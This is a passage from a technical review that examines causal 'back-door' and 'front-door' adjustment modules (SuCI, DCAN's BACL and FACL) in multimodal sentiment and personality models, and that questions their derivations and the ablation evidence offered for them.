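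In *Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed SuCI to be added to existing models that recognise sentiment or humour in video. They treat the speaker's identity as the confounder. In their example, three speakers in the training data tend to use the words "but" and "just" when expressing negative feelings. A model learns to associate these words with negative sentiment and misjudges a fourth speaker who uses them differently.

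SuCI first combines the frames of each channel into one vector, giving more weight to informative frames. A small network then converts the text, video and sound vectors into a description of the speaker. Two other networks guide the training of this small network. One must be able to identify the speaker from the description. The other predicts the sentiment from the description, and training pushes its output towards equal values for all sentiments, so that the description contains as little information about the sentiment as possible.

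SuCI then averages the descriptions of all clips from speaker i to form the dictionary entry z_i, which it updates after each pass through the training data. For a new clip with features m, it calculates attention weights ψ_i by comparing m with each entry. Its output is

W_m m + W_h Σ_i ψ_i P(z_i) z_i,

where W_m and W_h are learned matrices and P(z_i) is the speaker's share of the training clips. Back-door adjustment with NWGM would use only P(z_i) as the weight. The extra factor ψ_i depends on the clip, so speakers who resemble the clip in the learned comparison count for more. The combined weights also do not add up to 1. With 50 speakers who each supply the same number of clips, they add up to 1/50, although W_h can compensate for the smaller scale.

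Xu and colleagues removed each factor in turn, using two base models on three datasets, and found little effect. The full SuCI method had raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points. Removing P(z_i), the factor that back-door adjustment requires, lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

SuCI kept 60% to 76% of its gain without the attention weights. In that version, the sum Σ_i P(z_i) z_i is the same for every clip, so SuCI adds a constant to the features. Most networks already learn such constants, known as bias terms. It is therefore doubtful that most of SuCI's gain comes from correcting for the speaker.

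### BACL: a dictionary of demographic groups and words

DCAN's back-door module, BACL (Back-door Adjustment Causal Learning), has a separate dictionary for each channel. For video, Zhu and colleagues store one vector per combination of race, gender and age. In each training step, the module averages the vectors of the current clips from a group and moves the stored vector slightly towards that average:

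new entry = β × old entry + (1 − β) × current average.

With β = 0.9, for example, the current clips would contribute 10% of the new entry. The sound dictionary works the same way, but the module first reduces each recording to one vector meant to capture lasting qualities such as timbre.

Entries for small groups are likely to be unreliable. About 3% of the people in CFI-V2 are Asian, which suggests roughly 180 of the 6,000 training clips. Splitting these clips by two genders and eight age groups leaves an average of about 11 per entry, and several may show the same person. An entry may therefore reflect a few individuals more than a demographic group.

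For text, the module keeps words whose bias score, described earlier, exceeds a threshold. A speaker's age may influence their use of slang, but the slang words are part of the transcript, and so part of X, rather than values of a confounder. The bias score also favours common words because it is a difference between rates rather than a ratio. If "and" occurs 3.1 times per transcript in one group and 2.7 times in another, it scores 0.4, while a slang word with rates of 0.30 and 0.05 scores only 0.25, although the slang word is a much better indicator of age.

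The dictionary size is 128, but the labels described earlier give CFI-V2 at most 48 demographic combinations. The number may refer to the words, or the module may divide age more finely than those labels do.

When a clip arrives, the module compares its vector X with each entry c_i and calculates

α_i = softmax((W_Q X)·(W_K c_i) / √d), R = Σ_i α_i c_i, F = X + γR.

W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, d is the length of the vectors, and softmax makes the weights α_i positive with a sum of 1. R is the resulting mixture of dictionary entries. The learned number γ controls how much of R the module adds to the clip's vector, and the rest of DCAN takes F as input.

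### The modules compared with the formula

| | Landeiro and Culotta's classifier | SuCI | BACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the confounder | Two recorded groups | Training speakers | Demographic groups, or words |
| Weights | P(c) | Attention × P(c) | Attention only |
| What it averages | Predictions | Feature vectors | Feature vectors |
| Predictor receives the person's own recorded value in training | Yes | No | No |

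BACL's weights depend on X and do not include P(c). Attention compares the clip with each group's average vector, so it may well give most weight to the entries for young women when the clip is of a young woman. The weights would then resemble P(c | X), which back-door adjustment is supposed to replace with P(c). The matrices W_Q and W_K could learn a different comparison, but nothing in Zhu and colleagues' formulas makes the weights equal P(c).

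The module also adds a vector without deleting anything from X. Suppose one number in the vector represents gender, with +1 for women and −1 for men, and the dictionary has one entry for each. If attention puts 90% of the weight on the matching entry, R is 0.8 for a woman and −0.8 for a man. With γ = 0.5, the values in F are 1.4 and −1.4, so the difference between them grows from 2 to 2.8. With γ = −1, it would shrink to 0.4. The module could learn to remove much of the gender information, but the training objective does little to encourage this. DCAN's training minimises the squared error of the trait scores plus a penalty on large weights, and neither part discourages the use of gender. If gender helps to predict the training labels, the error is likely to be lower when the information stays.

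Replacing the attention weights with P(c) would follow the formula more closely but would not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues simplify the adjusted prediction to

f_X(X) + E_c[f_c(c)],

where the second term is the average contribution of the confounder over the whole population. This average is the same for everyone. If 55% of the speakers are women, R in the example becomes 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 for every clip, and the difference between women and men in F remains exactly 2. An exact version of this additive design would thus amount to another bias term.

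Like BACL, Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment ends in an average over the population and uses an additive score. It can work because the classifier receives each person's recorded gender in training and can attribute the effect of gender to that input. At prediction, the average replaces the recorded gender, which removes the effect. BACL uses the recorded groups only to build its dictionary. Its predictor receives the same kind of mixture R in training and at prediction, so there is no separate gender effect for the average to cancel.

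### Effects during training

A module that does not carry out the formula may still change what a network learns, so an objection to the formula it uses does not rule out an effect. DeVLBERT, an image and text model examined by Cornille and colleagues, uses its confounder dictionary only in pretraining, a first stage of training on a large general dataset. The extra parts serve only to influence the other weights, and the model's developers discard them before applying it to its final tasks.

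Landeiro and Culotta's text classifier shows that the influence can be real, because their method reduced the weights on gendered words during training, before any averaging. BACL could in principle do something similar. If the mixture R supplies information about the speaker's group, the layers that produce X may represent less of that information and more of the speaker's behaviour. However, R is still part of F when DCAN makes a prediction, so the group information would only have moved within the model.

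A dictionary may also help for reasons unrelated to confounding. Cornille and colleagues suggested that it keeps a network's features close to their class average, which could make the network less sensitive to quirks of individual training examples. This might raise accuracy even if the model relied on age and gender as much as before. But when the researchers retrained DeVLBERT and the model it is based on under the same conditions, they found no consistent benefit from the dictionary.

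A version of BACL closer to Landeiro and Culotta's method would add the entry for the speaker's own recorded group during training and the average of the entries, weighted by P(c), at prediction. The overlap problem would remain because the video would still show the speaker's gender. Training would therefore need a penalty or another constraint to make the network take gender from the entry. Probing X and F for age and gender would show whether the present module reduces this information, and editing a speaker's apparent age or gender would show whether the predictions still depend on it.

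## Front-door adjustment for unrecorded confounders

Back-door adjustment needs a recorded value of the confounder for everyone in the training data. Video datasets rarely record a speaker's mood, family background or usual way of filming themselves. Without these records, researchers cannot group speakers by the confounder to estimate P(Y | X, c) or P(c). Such factors can still mislead a model. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a baseline model overrates a speaker's openness because the speaker is smiling, which may reflect only a passing mood. *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with image filters and composition, which may go along with false news in the training data without making a story false.

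Front-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1995, avoids the need for these records. It uses an intermediate variable M, called a mediator, through which X affects Y:

X → M → Y, and X ← U → Y,

where U is the unrecorded confounder.

### The formula and its conditions

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, derive the formula in two steps. Nothing confounds X and M in this graph, so the effect of X on M is simply what the data show:

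P(M | do(X)) = P(M | X).

M and Y are confounded, through the path M ← X ← U → Y. But X lies on that path and is recorded, so back-door adjustment for X gives the effect of M on Y:

P(Y | do(M)) = Σ_x′ P(Y | M, x′) P(x′).

Here x′ runs over all values of the input. Chaining the two effects gives the front-door formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_m P(m | X) Σ_x′ P(Y | m, x′) P(x′).

The formula gives the causal effect if three conditions hold:

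- M lies on every directed path from X to Y, so that X has no other way of affecting Y.
- No unblocked back-door path connects X and M.
- X blocks every back-door path between M and Y.

*An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) adds the overlap requirement P(x, m) > 0, which means that every value of the input must occur with every value of the mediator.

### A worked example with cameras

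Suppose that half of the speakers in a set of video interviews come from well-off families, but nobody has recorded which ones. Of the well-off speakers, 80% use a good camera, compared with 20% of the others. Viewers prefer sharp videos. They also prefer well-off speakers, perhaps because of the speakers' accents. A good camera produces a sharp video 90% of the time and a cheap camera does so 30% of the time, whoever is using it.

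| | Videos that are sharp | High rating if sharp | High rating if blurred | High rating overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good camera | 90% | 72% | 52% | 70% |
| Cheap camera | 30% | 48% | 28% | 34% |

The overall gap between the cameras is 36 points, but part of it comes from family background. To find the effect of sharpness, average over the two cameras, each of which half of the speakers use. Sharp videos get 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 48 = 60% high ratings and blurred ones get 40%. Then apply each camera's share of sharp videos:

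- Good camera: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58%.
- Cheap camera: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46%.

A good camera therefore raises the share of high ratings by 12 points, and background accounts for the other 24. This is correct because the table is based on the assumption that sharpness adds 20 points for everyone and a good camera makes sharpness 60 points more likely (0.6 × 20 = 12). The calculation did not use anyone's family background.

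Mediators that satisfy the front-door criterion are hard to find in practice. According to *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024), researchers have rarely used the criterion in empirical work, and it is virtually absent from the social sciences.

### How FACL works

DCAN's front-door module, FACL (Front-door Adjustment Causal Learning), receives the vector F that BACL produces for each channel. FACL has no recorded mediator, so it builds one from the training data.

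Zhu and colleagues first cluster the feature vectors of all training clips with K-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. They then pick representative vectors from each cluster and store them in two dictionaries. The 64 entries d_j of the mediator dictionary represent the possible values of M, and the entries g_k of the global dictionary represent the range of inputs x′.

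For a new clip, FACL compares F with the entries of each dictionary and calculates two sets of attention weights, a_j and b_k, in the same way as BACL. It uses them to form two mixtures:

D = Σ_j a_j d_j, G = Σ_k b_k g_k.

D stands in for the average over m given X, and G for the average over x′. A linear layer then combines them:

U = W_d D + W_g G,

where W_d and W_g are learned matrices. (U here is Zhu and colleagues' name for the output, not the unrecorded confounder.) The justification is again NWGM. DCAN passes U to the fusion step in place of F, so everything it knows about the clip from then on has passed through mixtures of stored vectors.

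The weights b_k have the same fault as BACL's. They depend on the clip, while the formula uses the overall frequencies P(x′). If the dictionary has one entry for bright rooms and one for dim rooms, G can give more weight to the "bright" entry for a clip filmed in a bright room, so the recording habit still affects the prediction.

Zhu and colleagues use attention because they consider it infeasible to estimate the averages directly in such a high-dimensional space. But a linear layer needs only the mean of x′, and averaging the training vectors once gives that mean. G would then be identical for every clip, and W_g G would be one more bias term, as in the exact version of BACL. The remaining term, W_d D, would be an ordinary learned layer.

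The camera calculation worked because the data included ratings for each combination of camera and sharpness, which separated the contribution of background from that of sharpness. FACL has no corresponding step. It builds both dictionaries the same way from the same kind of features, and only the learned matrices distinguish the "mediator" from the "input".

*Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design before DCAN. Its modules, named BACL and FACL, use nearly the same equations in a model that follows written directions through a building. The unrecorded confounders in that setting include decoration styles and phrasing habits. The paper's derivation also starts from P(x′) and then replaces it with weights calculated from the current input. However, its mediator consists of features of the current input rather than a dictionary,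 and a gate mixes the module's output with the original features.

### DCAN and the front-door conditions

Zhu and colleagues' own causal graph breaks one of the conditions. They draw the unrecorded confounder, such as a passing emotional state, with arrows to both the input and the mediator:

X ← C_u → M.

This is an unblocked back-door path between X and M. The front-door formula may still be correct, since *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) shows that it holds in some graphs that violate the second or third condition. Only the first condition, that M lies on every directed path from X to Y, is always necessary.

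DCAN's graph is not one of these exceptions, as a change to the camera example shows. Suppose family background no longer affects ratings directly, but well-off speakers have better lighting. A video is sharp 90% of the time with a good camera and good lighting, 50% with only one of them, and 10% with neither. Sharp videos get a high rating 70% of the time, and blurred ones 30%.

If everyone had a good camera, 70% of the videos would be sharp, and if everyone had a cheap one, 30% would be. The true effect of the camera is therefore 0.4 × 40 = 16 points. In the data, 82% of good-camera videos and 18% of cheap-camera videos are sharp, because people with good cameras tend to have good lighting too. The raw gap in ratings is therefore 0.64 × 40, or about 26 points. The front-door formula also gives 26, because the camera makes no difference to the ratings of equally sharp videos, so averaging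 over cameras changes nothing.

The same happens in DCAN's graph in general. If BACL has already dealt with age, gender and race, then Y depends only on M, and the formula reduces to P(Y | X), the ordinary prediction that the formula was meant to replace.

Perhaps the arrow should point to the trait instead of the mediator, since the paper also says that confounders affect both features and predictions. That would fix the graph. In the network, M is a vector calculated from the video, so mood can affect it only through the video, and the condition on X and M holds automatically. But the indispensable condition, that M carries the video's effect on the trait, fails. The people who rated the CFI-V2 clips watched the clips and never saw DCAN's vectors. Changing a vector would change DCAN's output but not the rating, so the video's whole effect on the rating bypasses M. In DMSP, the video has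 no effect on the questionnaire score at all.

Overlap also fails, because a calculated M has exactly one value for each input, while the formula requires the labels people would receive if they had one clip's M and another clip's X. In the first camera example, this would be like every good camera producing a sharp video and every cheap one a blurred video. The data would then contain only two of the four combinations, with high ratings in 72% and 28% of cases. The 44-point gap could come from sharpness, background or any mixture of the two.

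If the software instead drew one of the 64 entries at random, using the attention weights as probabilities, every entry could occur with every clip and overlap would hold. But the draw could not affect a label that already exists, so P(Y | m, x′) would equal P(Y | x′), and the formula would return P(Y), the same prediction for everyone.

### Can a learned variable replace a missing record?

FACL's dictionaries are an attempt to learn unrecorded confounders from the inputs. Statisticians have debated a similar idea since Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed the "deconfounder" in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018). It applies when many causes may affect one outcome, as when each actor in a film may affect its revenue. An unrecorded confounder that influences several causes makes them correlated. The method therefore fits a factor model, which explains the correlations through a few hidden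 variables. It then estimates these variables for each film and adjusts for them as if they had been recorded. In video, mood affects the face, voice and words together, so their correlations might similarly reveal it.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, objected that a variable can account for the correlations among the causes and still miss the confounding. In their simplest example there are two causes, each 0 or 1, and a third variable W that represents how a person would fare under some fixed treatment. These four cases are equally common:

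| Cause 1 | Cause 2 | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The causes are unrelated to each other, so even a coin toss can serve as the hidden variable of a factor model. But W can be worked out exactly from the two causes together, so people with different causes would have had different outcomes even if their causes had been the same. Adjusting for the coin toss does not remove this difference.

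Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that the example breaks their assumptions, because the causes must determine the substitute confounder exactly and they do not determine a coin toss. They also made explicit that some variable must exist that both separates the causes and, with the recorded variables, accounts for all confounding. Ogburn and colleagues accepted that these assumptions are enough to control confounding, but pointed out that they create an overlap problem, because if the causes determine the substitute, no one can observe the same causes with a different value of it. Ogburn and colleagues compared this to asking for the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei acknowledged that overlap fails for the full set of causes and relied on further technical assumptions to get around it.

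D'Amour (2019) argues in *Comment* that many different causal effects fit the data equally well if the causes measure the confounder imperfectly, while overlap fails if they measure it perfectly. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019), also by D'Amour, gives a linear example of imperfect measurement in which the data cannot rule out effects of the opposite sign or nearly twice the true size. It also proves that, without assumptions about the form of the relationship between causes, confounder and outcome, the effects are recoverable only if there is no confounding. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, credit the method with opening a new line of research but agree that it needs additional restrictions, which may severely limit its use.

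Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, make a simpler point. A substitute calculated from the causes contains no information that the causes lack:

E[Y | A, f(A)] = E[Y | A].

They proved that, under the deconfounder's own assumptions, a sufficiently flexible regression on the causes alone also approaches the right answer as the number of causes grows. They repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither method was reliably better. On real film data, both gave absurd results. The comic-book writer Stan Lee, who appears in Marvel films for a total of 200 seconds, was estimated to have caused $15.5 billion in revenue. Adjusting for each film's budget gave far more reasonable estimates, although budget is the kind of shared confounder that the factor model should have captured.

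The equation applies directly to FACL, since D and G are both calculated from F. They give the rest of DCAN no information about a speaker's mood that F does not already contain. Video also fits the deconfounder's assumptions poorly, because what a speaker does at one moment affects what they do next. In an earlier reply to critics, Wang and Blei (2019) advise against using the method when the causes affect one another, as in a time series, and they do not present it as a substitute for measuring confounders.

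Several of these researchers end up relying on more measurement. *Multiple Causes* (2019) uses some of the causes as proxies, or indirect measurements, of the confounder when estimating the effects of the others. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) extends front-door adjustment to cases where a hidden variable affects the input, the mediator and the outcome. The method needs two recorded proxies that vary enough with the hidden variable, which the data cannot confirm. If the hidden variable is mood, a short questionnaire before filming might supply one proxy. Under each of the paper's three sets of assumptions, at least one proxy must be unrelated to the input except through the hidden variable, so a vector calculated from the video would not normally qualify.

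### Judging the module by its results

Even without the causal claim, one can defend the FACL module as a regularizer, meaning anything that steers a network towards some solutions over others. A regularizer is worth using if it improves the network's predictions when the misleading correlations change.

FACL could plausibly weaken the shortcut through speaker identity. DCAN passes on only mixtures of stored vectors, so details peculiar to one clip, such as the speaker's living room, may get lost. But K-means groups clips by whatever varies most in their features, which could just as well be lighting or gender. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

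*Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (Patil, Maharana and Bansal, 2023) tests two related methods on answering questions about images. Both start from a model that has learned shortcuts and compress its features, on the theory that compression preserves the simplest predictive patterns. One method, ATE-D, clusters the compressed features into a dictionary of substitute confounders and gives less weight to features that resemble its entries. The other, TE-D, subtracts the compressed features from the originals.

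| Accuracy | Original model | ATE-D | TE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test (GQA) | 59.8% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| Shifted test (GQA-OOD) | 54.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Shifted test (VQA-CP) | 41.2% | 42.2% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 2.2 points on the shifted tests and hardly changed on the ordinary one, roughly as expected if the methods weakened a shortcut. Patil and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the features that resembled the dictionary entries, and accuracy on shifted data fell significantly. The dictionary therefore seems to have captured misleading patterns, whether or not they are confounders in the causal sense. However, the gains are small. A competing method, GenB, reached 52.8% on VQA-CP, and Patil and colleagues concede that balancing or adding to the training data works better than correcting features.

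No one has yet tested FACL this way. Zhu and colleagues test DCAN on shifted data, but they compare it only with PMGRT, a different model, and not with a version of DCAN that lacks FACL. The shifts are also in age, gender and ethnicity, the recorded attributes that BACL is supposed to handle. A test of FACL would change something nobody recorded in the training data, for example by filming the same people on different days and with different cameras, and compare DCAN's errors with and without FACL.

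## What removing a confounder module measures

Researchers who add a causal module to a network usually defend it with an ablation, in which they retrain the network without the module and test it again. If accuracy falls, they conclude that the module had been removing the influence of confounders. Zhu and colleagues reason this way about both of DCAN's modules. Accuracy fell without BACL, which is meant to correct for recorded age, gender and race, and they took this as confirmation that demographic confounders distort personality predictions. Accuracy also fell without FACL, from which they concluded that unrecorded confounders have a substantial effect.

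Papers in this literature often treat a drop in performance after removing a causal module as evidence that the module reduced confounding. Liu and colleagues removed each of three causal modules from their fake-news detector. Removing the module for misleading words made the most difference, so they inferred that such words introduce the most spurious correlations. *Cross-modal Causal Intervention for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* (2025) describes removing a front-door stage and a fusion module together, which lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The paper concludes that front-door adjustment "effectively mitigates the influence of confounders". However, the AUC fell by only 0.5 points, so the model still ranked patients almost as well as before. Much of the lost accuracy may come from a shift in the model's decision thresholds between diagnoses.

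The argument needs three assumptions:

- The module removes shortcuts and does nothing else that affects accuracy.
- Accuracy falls without the module by more than it varies by chance.
- On the test in question, a model scores lower if it uses the shortcuts.

If all three hold, the fall in accuracy shows roughly how much the shortcuts were harming the model.

### DCAN's ablation results

| Version of DCAN | CFI-V2 accuracy | CFI-V2 correlation | CFI-V2 R² | DMSP accuracy |
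|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.9211 | 0.738 | 0.5446 | 0.9290 |
| Without BACL | 0.9165 | 0.717 | 0.5351 | 0.9266 |
| Without FACL | 0.9160 | 0.710 | 0.5236 | 0.9194 |
| Without both | 0.9147 | 0.708 | 0.5454 | 0.9092 |

Accuracy and the correlation between predictions and labels are lower in every reduced version than in the full model. But R² is slightly higher with both modules removed, which is probably an error. For a single trait, R² cannot exceed the square of the correlation, here about 0.50, and averaging over five traits raises that limit only slightly unless their correlations are very different. R² also exceeds the limit by about 0.02 in the versions with one module removed, so the R² column is weak evidence for or against the modules.

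Two of the DMSP accuracies do not match the average of the four trait scores printed beside them. The averages are 0.9166 without FACL and 0.9062 with both modules removed, each about 0.003 below the printed accuracy. Using these lower values would make the modules look somewhat more useful but would not change the patterns described below.

Some of the loss may come from poorly scaled predictions rather than poorer recognition of personality. Zhu and colleagues also report the concordance correlation, which is lower when the predictions' average or spread differs from that of the labels. Without FACL it fell from 0.714 to 0.665, proportionally more than the ordinary correlation did, so the reduced model's predictions matched the labels less well in average or spread. Researchers can often correct this by rescaling the predictions after training.

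DCAN's accuracy is 1.21 percentage points higher than its best competitor's on DMSP but only 0.12 points higher on CFI-V2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger demographic biases in DMSP. But removing BACL, the module for recorded age and gender, lowered accuracy by 0.24 points on DMSP and 0.46 points on CFI-V2. If their explanation were right, the drop should have been larger on DMSP. Removing FACL lowered accuracy on DMSP by 0.96 points.

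The losses on DMSP are also uneven across traits. Removing both modules lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for feeling or thinking and by 3.7 for intuition or sensing, but by less than 0.6 for each of the other two traits. Zhu and colleagues consider feeling or thinking especially prone to gender stereotypes, which might explain the largest loss. But removing BACL alone lowered that trait's accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 when only FACL was removed.

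### Single and joint effects

Each module's contribution depends on whether the other is present. The table gives the accuracy gain, in points, from adding a module.

| Module added | CFI-V2 | DMSP |
|---|---|---|
| BACL, with FACL already present | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| BACL, without FACL | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| FACL, with BACL already present | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| FACL, without BACL | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| Both | 0.64 | 1.98 |

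On CFI-V2, removing BACL lowers performance by 0.46 points and removing FACL lowers it by 0.51. Removing both lowers it by 0.64, less than the 0.97 sum of the separate losses. On DMSP, removing both lowers performance by 1.98 points, more than the 1.20 sum of the separate losses. The modules thus seem to have overlapping effects on CFI-V2 and to reinforce each other on DMSP.

The performance lost by removing one module therefore can't be read as the harm done by one kind of confounder. Age and gender in the data are the same in both comparisons, yet BACL appears more useful on CFI-V2 when FACL is present and far more useful on DMSP when FACL is absent. The second result is what the explanation based on demographic bias would predict.

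The fake-news detector shows the same problem. Removing its three modules one at a time lowers accuracy by 3.88, 2.78 and 1.85 points, a total of 8.51, but removing all three together lowers it by 5.18. If each loss measured the harm from a separate confounder, the three would account for 164% of the total harm. In F1, the individual losses add up to 3.40 points and the joint loss is 3.59, so the size of the mismatch depends on the metric.

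Two modules could each remove a different real confounder and still have overlapping effects on accuracy, so effects that do not add up do not prove that the modules are useless. But when the effects do not add up, the accuracy lost by removing one module depends on the rest of the network, and an ablation that removes one module at a time cannot show how it depends on it.

### Variation between training runs

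Zhu and colleagues average their results over three training runs but give no measure of how much the runs differed. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a 0.24-point drop is larger than the variation between runs. DMSP's small test set adds uncertainty.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends at least 10 runs as a practical minimum. To compare two versions, researchers should train both from the same random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and look at the difference for each seed. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is roughly

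n ≈ 8 / (Δ/s)²,

where Δ is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences between seeds. With three pairs, Δ must be at least 1.6 times as large as s, and the approximation is optimistic for so few pairs. BACL's 0.24 points on DMSP would meet this standard only if s were below 0.15 points. Its 0.46 points on CFI-V2 would allow an s of up to 0.28.

The losses may well be real, since every reduced version scored lower on both datasets. The uncertainty matters most for finer comparisons, such as which module contributes more. On CFI-V2, the versions without BACL and without FACL differ by only 0.05 points.

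### What else the ablation changes

Removing a module also removes its learned weights. BACL has two learned square matrices for comparing a clip with its dictionary. FACL has four such matrices and another two for combining the results. The encoders stay fixed, so these matrices may make up a large part of DCAN's trainable weights. A network with fewer trainable weights may do worse for reasons unrelated to confounding.

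Removing FACL also changes the input to the rest of the network. Without it, the fusion step compares vectors that are no longer mixtures of stored vectors and have not passed through FACL's learned matrices. Accuracy could fall simply because these vectors are harder to compare.

FACL may also act as a regularizer by discarding details of individual clips, which could raise accuracy whether or not those details are related to a confounder. The single-channel results on DMSP are consistent with this. The full model scores 0.9251 from the transcript alone, so removing all pictures and sound lowers the score by only 0.4 points. Removing both modules lowers it by 2 points, although the modules supply no new recording of the speaker.

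Training settings can put the reduced version at a further disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues compared learning rates, batch sizes and penalties on large weights for DCAN and chose the combination that worked best. If they kept those settings for the ablations, they trained the reduced versions with settings chosen for the full model.

The reduced model, DCAN without either module, is also a weak baseline, since it scores lower on CFI-V2 than eight of DCAN's nine competitors. The best competitor, PMGRT, has no module for confounders and reaches 0.9199 with a network designed to capture links over time and between channels. That is 0.52 points above the reduced model, which is most of the 0.64 points that the two modules add. An improvement of this size therefore does not require removing a confounder.

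### Gains on an ordinary test

Even a large, repeatable drop in score would not show that shortcuts had been harming the model. A cue that works in both the training and test data raises the score, as in the gesture example, so removing the cue should lower it.

Gender is a weak but useful cue for some traits in CFI-V2. Its correlation with extraversion is 0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in that trait. A rule based only on gender would score roughly 0.3 points above a constant guess. If BACL removed this cue, its extraversion score should fall by up to that amount. But accuracy on CFI-V2, averaged over the five traits, is 0.46 points higher with BACL. Removing a shortcut can raise an ordinary score if the shortcut had kept the network from learning a better pattern, but any other improvement to the network can also raise it, and the ablation cannot distinguish the two.

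Whether removing a confounder should raise or lower accuracy depends on how researchers split the data. SuCI, which treats the speaker as the confounder, has a more suitable test than CFI-V2. MOSI, a collection of video clips labelled for sentiment, keeps all clips from a video in the same set. One speaker's habit of saying "but" when unhappy is therefore unlikely to help with the test clips, and a model that ignores it should score higher. Liu and colleagues split their fake-news data by date, so words that marked false stories in the older training data may be less useful on the test data. In both cases a rise in accuracy fits the causal explanation better than it does for CFI-V2, though it does not rule out the other explanations.

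### Placebo modules

Drug trials give some patients a placebo because taking any pill can have an effect. The equivalent for a network is to replace a module with one of the same design but without the ingredient that is supposed to work. Krishnamachari calls this a component swap and considers it the most rigorous kind of ablation when a component has a natural simpler substitute.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, used placebos to test two methods, HINT and SCR. Both methods train a model that answers questions about images to rely on the parts of the image that people consider relevant to the question. The researchers tested the models on VQA-CP, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a model that merely learns the common answers does badly. As placebos, they trained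 the same model to rely on irrelevant or random parts of the image.

| Parts of the image used in the extra training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

An ordinary ablation compares only the first two rows, which would make the relevant regions appear responsible for a gain of 8 or 9 points. But the placebos produced the same gain, and the differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 90% of them.

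The extra training had apparently worked by making the model rely less on which answers were common. Its accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to about 75% when the extra training used the relevant regions. Shrestha and colleagues then tried a much cruder method, in which they also trained the model to reject every possible answer for 1% of the training examples. This method reached 48.9% accuracy without information about the image regions.

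HINT and SCR did weaken a shortcut. With relevant regions, accuracy rose on the shifted test and fell from 64.4% to 61.3% on an ordinary one, as expected. But the explanation for the improvement was wrong. A shifted test can show that a method reduces reliance on a shortcut, but a placebo is needed to show which part of the method is responsible.

### Substitute dictionaries in SuCI

Xu and colleagues tested several substitutes for SuCI's dictionary of speakers. The table shows the results for MISA, an existing sentiment model, on MOSI.

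| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MISA alone | 81.8% |
| MISA with SuCI | 83.3% |
| SuCI without the speaker frequencies P(z) | 83.0% |
| SuCI with clusters instead of speakers | 82.8% |
| SuCI with random vectors | 79.3% |

The test set has only 686 clips, so SuCI's gain of 1.5 points is about 10 more correct answers, and the 0.3-point drop without P(z) is about 2 fewer.

MISA scores higher with no module than with random vectors in place of the speaker dictionary, so the random vectors were harmful rather than neutral. Xu and colleagues regard the poor result with random vectors as support for their dictionary. Compared with random vectors, the dictionary seems to be worth 4 points, but SuCI as a whole adds only 1.5 points to MISA. The random version also scored below the plain model in four of the other five combinations of model and dataset. In the fifth, its accuracy is printed as 84.05%,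 which is probably a misprint because it is more than 13 points above the full method's accuracy.

*Dual Causal Inference* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about medical images. The model combines a back-door module with a module based on instrumental variables, another causal method. On the VQA-RAD dataset, accuracy was 82.5% for the full model and 81.4% without the back-door module. With random vectors in the back-door dictionary, accuracy fell to 76.5%, below the 78.3% of a model with neither module. The paper cites the drop from 82.5% to 76.5% as evidence that meaningful dictionary entries matter. The 1.1 points lost by removing the module are a better estimate of what it adds.

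Clusters are a fairer substitute because their entries resemble real clips. K-means formed them without using the speakers' identities, and this version kept between 31% and 67% of SuCI's gain across the two base models and three datasets. So a good part of the gain does not require a dictionary organised by speaker. However, clips of the same person look and sound alike, so K-means may still have partly grouped them by speaker.

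Speaker information does seem to contribute to SuCI's gain. SuCI includes a small network that must identify the speaker from the description stored in the dictionary. Without this network, SuCI kept between 27% and 76% of its gain. This suggests that the descriptions work better when they are specific to a speaker, but it does not show that they work through back-door adjustment. SuCI kept 80% to 92% of its gain without the frequencies P(z), which that adjustment requires.

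### Retraining DeVLBERT

In the most thorough check of a confounder dictionary, Cornille and colleagues retrained DeVLBERT and ViLBERT, the model DeVLBERT is based on. DeVLBERT's developers had reported that it outperformed ViLBERT on several tasks and attributed the improvement to removing confounding.

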